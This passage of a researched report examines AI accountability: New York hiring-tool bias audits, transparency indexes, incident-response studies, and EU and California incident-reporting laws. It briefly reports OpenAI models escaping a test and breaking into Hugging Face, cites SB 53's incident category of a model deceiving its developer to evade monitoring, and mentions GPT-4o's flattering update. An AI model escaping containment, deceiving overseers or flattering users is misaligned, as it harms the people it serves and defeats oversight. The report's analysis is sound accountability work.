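Job applicants can't test hiring software this way, because they usually see neither their own score nor anyone else's. New York City therefore made employers responsible for arranging audits. Its Local Law 144 covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

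The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Audits must report results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

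Under the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty to publish and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The law also puts its duties on employers, most of which lease their software from vendors. As with the sepsis alert, the customer has to check the product but usually can't fix it.

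### The missing audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers to see what applicants could find. They searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each site. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

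Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14, or about 5%, had published an audit. This is not a citywide estimate, because the researchers drew their sample mainly from employers that hired Cornell graduates and from leading providers of internships. They also included employers they already knew had published audits, which may have raised the figure.

It is tempting to conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law, but many may not have been subject to it. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. Suppose two employers use the same software to help choose whom to hire, and neither lets the score overrule other conclusions:

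| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight of the software's score | 40% | 40% |
| Weight of the interview | 30% | 45% |
| Weight of the CV | 30% | 15% |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | No |

The score has the same weight in both decisions, but only Employer A needs an audit. An applicant cannot know these weights.

An employer with no published audit may also not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it, or put the report somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". **Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many break the law.**

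Employers' replies did little to settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. This is the clearest change in practice in the study, but it is unclear whether applicants benefited. Employers don't have to publish bias figures for human recruiters, so nobody can compare recruiters with the tools.

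### The published audits

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from audits published by employers, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell short of that threshold. Several said they had clients who paid for a required audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

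Employers have a good reason to withhold bad audit results. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit could supply the evidence for it. A law that requires publication without protecting employers who publish can therefore discourage those with the worst results from publishing them.

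A larger set of audits had less favourable results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits in 44 reports, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This can be consistent with the earlier result because each audit can contain dozens of ratios. Nine of the 386 ratios were low, or about 2.3%. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, an audit with 30 ratios would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.977^30). A single low ratio is also weak evidence of discrimination, especially if the group is small.

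The missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the results by assuming that all these applicants belonged to one group. In the earlier example, suppose the tool had also assessed 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

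On this extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 can be poor reassurance, though neither estimates how many tools discriminate.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. Employers may rely on results pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if the pool contains little or none of their own data. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use "test data". In one audit, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, whatever the tool does.

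The yearly audits also cannot show whether the tools have improved. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Some employers and auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without a version number for the tool, a reader with both reports could not tell whether differences between them came from changes to the software or from a different set of applicants.

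### The enforcement of the law

When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The New York State Comptroller then audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

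DCWP reviewed the audits published by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff later examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison covers only companies that had published audits, so it excludes those that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them.

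To find other violations, DCWP relied on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Better call handling would help, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call.

DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could be especially useful because they would let the city check how an employer uses a score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and has become more aggressive under its commissioner, Sam Levine. Stricter enforcement of the hiring law seems more likely, but this is a law firm's forecast about the whole agency and doesn't show that employers have begun to comply.

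### Scoring the developers of AI models

Outsiders have tried scoring what developers disclose about the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

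In 2025, seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements, then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct mistakes or disclose more. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
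|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The editions are hard to compare, despite the large rise and fall in scores. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports, which disclosed many facts for the first time. In 2025 they kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies, which included the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time.

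Some of the decline was real. All six companies that appeared in every edition scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. A harder test could also have caused that, but companies stopped disclosing some facts, which is better evidence. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power and described how it enforced its usage policies. In 2025, it did not name a supplier, and the safety report for its newer model contained much less about enforcement.

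### Disclosure about use and impact

The indicators most relevant to review after launch were among those on which companies did worst.

| Topic | What the indicators cover | Average share of points |
|---|---|---:|
| Usage data | How much people use the model, where and for what | 25% |
| Impact | Which products use the model, who uses them, and what benefits result | 29% |
| Monitoring after release | Incidents, user feedback, outside testing and work with governments | 43% |
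| Acceptable use policy | What users may do and how the company enforces its rules | 69% |

Companies were much more willing to publish rules for users than evidence of what users did. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Anthropic did better than most on usage data because it had published analyses of a million conversations and of the work people did with its models.

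A company can score highly without telling the public much. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, received all the points for usage data, and IBM received 80%. Both said they lacked important information about how their customers used their models. Wan and colleagues may award a point for this admission if the company names who does have the information. This is fair to the company, since it can't publish what it doesn't know, but the public still doesn't learn how people use the model.

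The index can also miss useful disclosures. OpenAI scored 20% on usage data and 14% on impact. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had published significantly more than Anthropic about its chatbot's effects on mental health, but none of the 100 indicators covered this. Despite their weaknesses, OpenAI's figures on users in distress are more informative about a failed design assumption than many of the facts that earn a point.

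The indicators also don't cover whether evidence from use led a company to change its product. The closest indicator is the change log, which records updates but doesn't have to explain them, and every company scored that point.

### Disclosing a process, disclosing a result and changing a product

The Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, which grew out of a G7 initiative, is voluntary and open to organisations that develop, provide or use advanced AI. It relies on their written answers to a common set of questions about how they define risks, test their systems, use incident reports and involve outside experts.

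Microsoft answered in April 2025 that its product teams must have repeatable ways to collect feedback and deal with problems after release, and that it typically carries out a postmortem after an incident. When asked whether it used incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks, it answered only "yes". Its answers on incidents don't say how many there were or give an example of a product that changed as a result. They describe a sensible process but don't show how well it works.

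The cases in this section involve three quite different achievements:

| Achievement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a process | Microsoft describes how its teams handle incidents | Whether the process finds or fixes anything |
| Disclosing a result | An employer publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 | Whether anyone acts on it |
| Changing a product | Megvii releases a new version of its software | Whether the new version is better, until someone tests it |

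Disclosure does not automatically lead to improvement. Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose an audit result but not to act on it. The transparency index awards the same point for a risk evaluation whether the results are good or bad. That is reasonable for a measure of openness, but it means a customer can't conclude from a high score that a model is safe. A company can also improve a product without telling anyone, so a low score doesn't prove neglect.

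### Discipline or paperwork

The best argument for reporting is that it makes a company learn about itself and gives others commitments to hold it to. To answer 100 detailed questions, a company has to collect information from teams that may never have shared it with each other. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal processes for this in 2024 and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Once a commitment is public, critics can compare it with the product, as Steven Adler did when OpenAI released a flattering model that broke the company's published rules.

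Customers can add pressure if they have a reason to read the reports. In 2025, companies that sold their models mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as those that served both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary chatbot user to ask how the developer tested it. But the comparison includes only four business-focused companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored below the overall average.

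A company can raise its score without changing its product, which supports the argument that reporting rewards paperwork. Reports that companies prepared themselves scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, largely because the companies could add information that was not yet public, though the more open companies may also have been more willing to take part. IBM, the top scorer with 95, disclosed far more than its competitors, but almost all of its disclosures followed the format of the researchers' examples, so its score partly reflects how carefully it answered the questions.

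Paperwork does more harm when it falsely reassures people. One vendor of hiring software wrote that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. An applicant or employer who believed the vendor might stop asking questions, which would be worse than having no audit.

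The paperwork argument is more convincing for descriptions of a process, which companies can write well whether or not the process works, than for results that outsiders can reproduce. Buolamwini and Raji could check the companies' accounts of their reforms by running the same photos through the new software. They could do this because any customer could use the products and each photo had an agreed label. A hiring tool would be much harder for an outsider to test, since people disagree about who the best applicant was and the employer holds the records.

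Better rules could narrow this gap. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public archive in a standard format, keep old audits available, and identify the tool's version and the period the data come from. Researchers could then follow a tool from one year to the next, but employers could still decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply.

### Third-party assurance

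An outside examiner could also review both the process and the results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call this assurance, a term they borrow from accounting. They use "audit" to mean a review that mainly looks for faults in a system's outcomes after release. Assurance also covers how people designed, built and monitored the system. It can begin before release, and it aims to help those people improve the system.

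Their method begins with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. The examiner interviews these people, studies the data, models and test results, rates the system against a list of good practices, and recommends improvements in a final report. An examiner of a hiring tool could calculate its impact ratios and also ask who decides how much weight to give its score.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The early results were favourable, but two systems provide little evidence for judging a method meant for all kinds of AI, and Kim and colleagues say larger and longer studies are still needed.

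They argue that audits rarely hold organisations to account partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and overlook the organisation around it. Gender Shades fits this view poorly, since it tested only outputs and all three companies soon released better versions. Examining the organisation seems more useful for hiring tools, where the harm depends on how each employer uses the score.

Assurance also requires the company's cooperation. Buolamwini and Gebru could test facial analysis software without asking anyone, but an assurance examiner needs interviews and internal records, which a company can refuse to provide. The companies most willing to give access may be those with the least to hide. A regulator would have to require it from the others, as New York's DCWP has begun to consider with its plan for demonstrations of hiring tools.

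## Evidence from many companies and incidents

The companies in the earlier cases are mostly large, and each left an unusually full public record. When a small firm fixes or fails to fix its chatbot without saying so publicly, researchers have almost nothing to study. They have tried to fill this gap by questioning people who work on AI products and by collecting thousands of reported incidents. They have learned a good deal about what companies do but much less about whether it works.

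### More formal work, with the same shortages

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI work in companies. They searched databases in several disciplines, then followed citations until they found no new papers. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025.

Over those years the work became more formal. In the early studies, testing a product for unfair treatment of some groups often depended on one motivated employee, or began only after outsiders had complained. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for problems. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialist jobs, standard tests, mandatory checklists and standing committees. Some teams now have one part of a feedback loop, a database of user-reported failures.

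Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, so some of the change may reflect who took part. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously than before, though the interviews still measured only impressions.

The shortages have lasted. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack the expertise or training for responsible AI work, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Over 100 describe tools and guidelines as too general for real projects. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they picked.

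Companies seem to have become better at checking their designs than at reconsidering the assumptions behind them. Most review tools test a model's outputs, and few help a team revisit earlier choices, such as how it defined the problem or which data it used. Companies also tend to consult users late, when the core features are already fixed.

Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. They cite Edelman's research on US personnel departments, which set up formal procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of diligence even where practices hadn't changed. AI review groups could also become symbolic, and studies suggest that the few existing algorithm review boards often lack clear authority.

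**Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments.** Interviews were the main method in 106, with an average of 27 participants, and just three studies observed people at work. Interviews are a good way to learn why a review stalled, but they can't show whether products with reviews harm fewer people. Most of the studies predate the wide use of generative AI or don't focus on it, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the nine people who reviewed the studies work at Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are unfavorable to the industry.

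### What product managers report doing

Many engineers and ethics specialists see product managers as the people who decide whether a concern delays a launch. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs and interviewed 25 product managers. All of them used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

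Of those surveyed, 19.8% had taken none of the eight responsible-AI actions on the list. The others mostly chose actions that need little time or money.

| Action | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Took RAI training | 42.6% |
| Asked about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% |
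| Tested by deliberately attacking the system | 14.2% |

We can't conclude from this that a fifth of AI products get no review, because only half the respondents called themselves product managers, and some only used a chatbot in their own work. A colleague may also have done the checking. But if everyone assumes that a colleague has checked, a product can go unreviewed. In an interview, one manager at a company with many layers of approval said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

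The interviewees saw themselves as upholding rules that senior leaders had set, and few thought they could stop a product on their own judgement. One said that promotions depended on "shipping stuff". In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use would look like, which is harder to fix than a lack of tools.

Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to report attack testing. Smith and colleagues describe this as a fourteenfold difference, but their figure of 14.44 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences in probability. Odds compare the people who do something with those who don't, so if 5% of people without a policy did such testing, their odds would be 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives a probability of 43% for people with a policy, about nine times as high.

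Even a ninefold difference wouldn't prove that a policy causes testing. A company that already has a testing team is more likely to write a policy, and an employee who does the testing is more likely to know the policy exists.

### What companies do after an incident

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three public incident databases and used one news article for each. The AI model GPT-5-mini listed the responses that each article described, and found at least one in about 70% of the articles. It then gave each of 6,893 entries up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response.

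A single incident can need several labels. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline admitted that the advice was misleading and said it would update the chatbot, but it refused the refund. It also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

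The table gives the lowest and highest share of entries across the three databases.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---:|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a product, or limits on its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Payment or commercial restriction | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

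Monitoring after release has its own label, but it was not among the most common labels in any of the databases. Based on the published counts, it applied to at most about a quarter of the classified entries.

Investigations and restrictions are recorded far more often than denials, which is encouraging, but the difference may be overstated. The figure for denial is probably too low, because few articles cover a company's silence. The figure for investigations may be too high as a measure of what companies do, because the model received the label names but not their definitions and could have counted a police or regulatory inquiry as an "incident investigation".

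The labels also cover announcements that nobody verified. The technology site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after errors in its AI-written articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. CNET's owner temporarily paused AI-written articles, but neither of the two CNET entries has a restriction label. The method can therefore miss real changes as well as count promises that companies don't keep.

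Timing is another weakness. Popchanovska and colleagues used the first article linked to each incident, but a company may take months to investigate a fault and redesign a product. An early article about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 couldn't have mentioned the changes OpenAI made for people in distress that October. The study is a useful record of how organisations react in public, but it can't show how often they learn.

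### How developers find out

Someone has to notice a problem before a company can respond to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and recorded which of eight practices each one explicitly described.

| Practice | Developers with an explicit description, out of 11 |
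|---|---:|
| Payments to outsiders who find flaws | 8 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
| Monitoring of the model's outputs | 6 |
| Incident response | 5 |
| Deliberate attacks on the company's own systems | 5 |
| Routes for staff to raise concerns | 4 |
| Ways to trace outputs after they leave the product | 2 |

No developer described all eight. Meta's framework, which concentrates on assessment before release, did not explicitly describe any. But Meta also has an Oversight Board and a large system for handling users' reports, so a single document gives an incomplete picture of a company. Sidhu and colleagues say their survey does not reflect everything the companies do internally.

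Most of the eight practices are best suited to finding misuse, attacks and harmful outputs. A company could carry out all of them without checking whether people use its product for its intended purpose.

Automated monitoring has gaps even for technical faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In its other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the other services.

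Part of the gap may close as the services mature, because nearly half of them were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but a fluent wrong answer is harder to detect, and users often reported these answers.

The 38.3% shows that even a company with strong engineering depends on people to report many of its faults, so closing a complaints channel because the dashboard shows no problems would be a mistake. The figure doesn't measure how often people discover social harm, because most of the incidents were failures of reliability. Among the serious ones that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 49.8% involved poor performance, 35.7% failed deployments, and 14.5% invalid answers.

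### Duties to monitor and report

Governments have begun to require some of this work. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring. Providers of these systems must keep collecting performance data after release and update their technical documentation (Article 72), and they must report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73).

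A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other incidents, but does not have to report near misses.

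The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

California's law, known as SB 53, covers developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

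- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

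Only the last can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't cover deception in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

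Lawmakers also rely on assumptions about future harm, and one that California's lawmakers made soon proved wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, didn't cover the attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

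The flattering GPT-4o update would almost certainly have fallen outside California's definition too. These incident rules concern severe harm, so they give companies little reason to look for a mild fault that affects millions of people. The EU's monitoring duty could do more because it requires companies to keep gathering evidence even when nothing serious has happened, but it doesn't require them to ask whether the product was a good idea.

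### Real incidents and the new duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tested whether incident records show the monitoring and reporting that these rules call for. They started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database, one of the three databases that Popchanovska and colleagues used. They kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases outside their subject. They then used software to search the reports for words and other details that suggested a company had met each of nine requirements, drawn from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST.

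In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72. Of the incidents where the reporting duty in Article 73 seemed relevant, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. Companies more often acted once the harm was public, and 57.5% of the incidents involved a recall, suspension or shutdown. That is more than twice the share of restrictions that Popchanovska and colleagues found, which shows how much such figures depend on which cases are chosen and how they are coded.

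Mumtaz and colleagues call cases without evidence of monitoring "non-compliant", but they did not find that anyone broke the law. The EU's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and many of the incidents happened elsewhere. Journalists also have little reason to mention a company's monitoring plan or a confidential report to a regulator. The study shows that the public can rarely see evidence of monitoring, which matters for accountability, but it does not show that the monitoring didn't exist.

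Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of those, 21 (87.5%) fully or partly met the Article 72 standard, compared with 24 (5.3%) of the 456 that outsiders discovered.

This comparison is partly circular. The researchers judged whether a company had monitored its product by looking for certain keywords and checking how the incident came to light, so a company that detected its own incident was likely to score well for monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues don't discuss this problem, though they acknowledge that the 24 cases are few and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. They also note that the database probably leaves out many problems that companies found and fixed in private.

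### Why it is hard to show that review works

The public hears mostly about failures that involve famous companies and embarrassing features, because these make good stories. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reported that in summer 2026 Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week. A scheduling tool that gives warehouse staff worse shifts may do more damage without anyone writing about it.

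Successful reviews are even harder to see. If a review group persuades a team to remove a feature that seems dangerous, there is no incident to count. The company may believe it prevented a disaster, but it can't know what would have happened otherwise. The feature might have been harmless, or an engineer might have removed it anyway.

Comparing companies doesn't solve this, because the safer ones may both review more and fail less. Suppose there are 100 companies and reviews have no effect. Half the companies are well funded and each have a 10% chance of a serious failure each year, while the other half are short of money and each have a 30% chance. Reviews take place at 40 of the 50 well-funded companies and 10 of the 50 poorer ones.

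| | Companies | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With reviews | 50 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 14% |
| Without reviews | 50 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 26% |

The companies with reviews fail slightly more than half as often as those without, even though the reviews have no effect. A researcher who knew about the funding could compare companies with similar funding, and the difference would disappear. In practice, much of what makes a company careful, such as whether its managers listen to bad news, is hard to measure.

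Managers can also mistake a working review for a failing one, because a good review finds problems that people used to miss. Suppose a product has ten serious faults and its team knows about three. After a year of reviews, seven remain and the team knows about six. The product has improved, but the number of known faults has doubled. Managers who judge the review group by that number may close it just as it starts to work.

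### A study that could separate these explanations

A large company could get much better evidence on whether scheduled reviews work by introducing them to its product teams in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. This design suits a company that intends to give every team reviews eventually but can't start them all at once. Hospitals have tested a septic shock alert in a similar way.

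Suppose the company has 24 teams with released AI products and divides them at random into four groups of six.

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual meetings | Reviews | Reviews | Reviews | Reviews |
| B | Usual meetings | Usual meetings | Reviews | Reviews | Reviews |
| C | Usual meetings | Usual meetings | Usual meetings | Reviews | Reviews |
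| D | Usual meetings | Usual meetings | Usual meetings | Usual meetings | Reviews |

In each review, the team would compare its written design assumptions with evidence from use, and someone with the authority to change the product would attend. Before a team starts these reviews, it would spend the same amount of time discussing its ordinary performance figures. Otherwise the trial might show only that products improve when teams spend more time on them.

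Because the order is random, careful teams are no more likely than careless ones to start reviews early. Researchers would compare teams with and without reviews in the same quarter, so a new model that improved every product at once wouldn't make the reviews look effective. They would use the teams still waiting to estimate how many failures would have happened without reviews.

Trained assessors could count failures by reading 500 randomly chosen conversations from each product every quarter, without knowing which teams had begun the reviews. The teams shouldn't count their own failures, because the reviews would change how hard they looked for them. The assessors would need a definition of failure broad enough to include cases where the product served someone badly, or they would miss the same failures as the existing tests. The researchers should also record how long each team took to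 act on a problem and how many useful features it removed by mistake.

In the third quarter, the assessors would read 6,000 conversations from teams with reviews and 6,000 from teams without. If reviews reduced serious failures from 2% to 1.4%, the assessors would find about 84 failures in the first set and 120 in the second. If every conversation were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. But conversations with the same product tend to go wrong in the same ways, so the uncertainty would be greater. The researchers would have to combine all five quarters and account for each team's earlier record.

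Such a trial couldn't measure the effect on disasters that happen once in ten million conversations. Teams still waiting to start reviews might also copy ideas from those that had started, which would make the reviews look less useful than they were. One company's result might not apply to a start-up with six employees.

Companies that already run A/B tests on their products could do all of this. It may be harder to persuade one to register the plan in advance and let outsiders publish the result, since a finding that its reviews achieved nothing could be used against it in a lawsuit.
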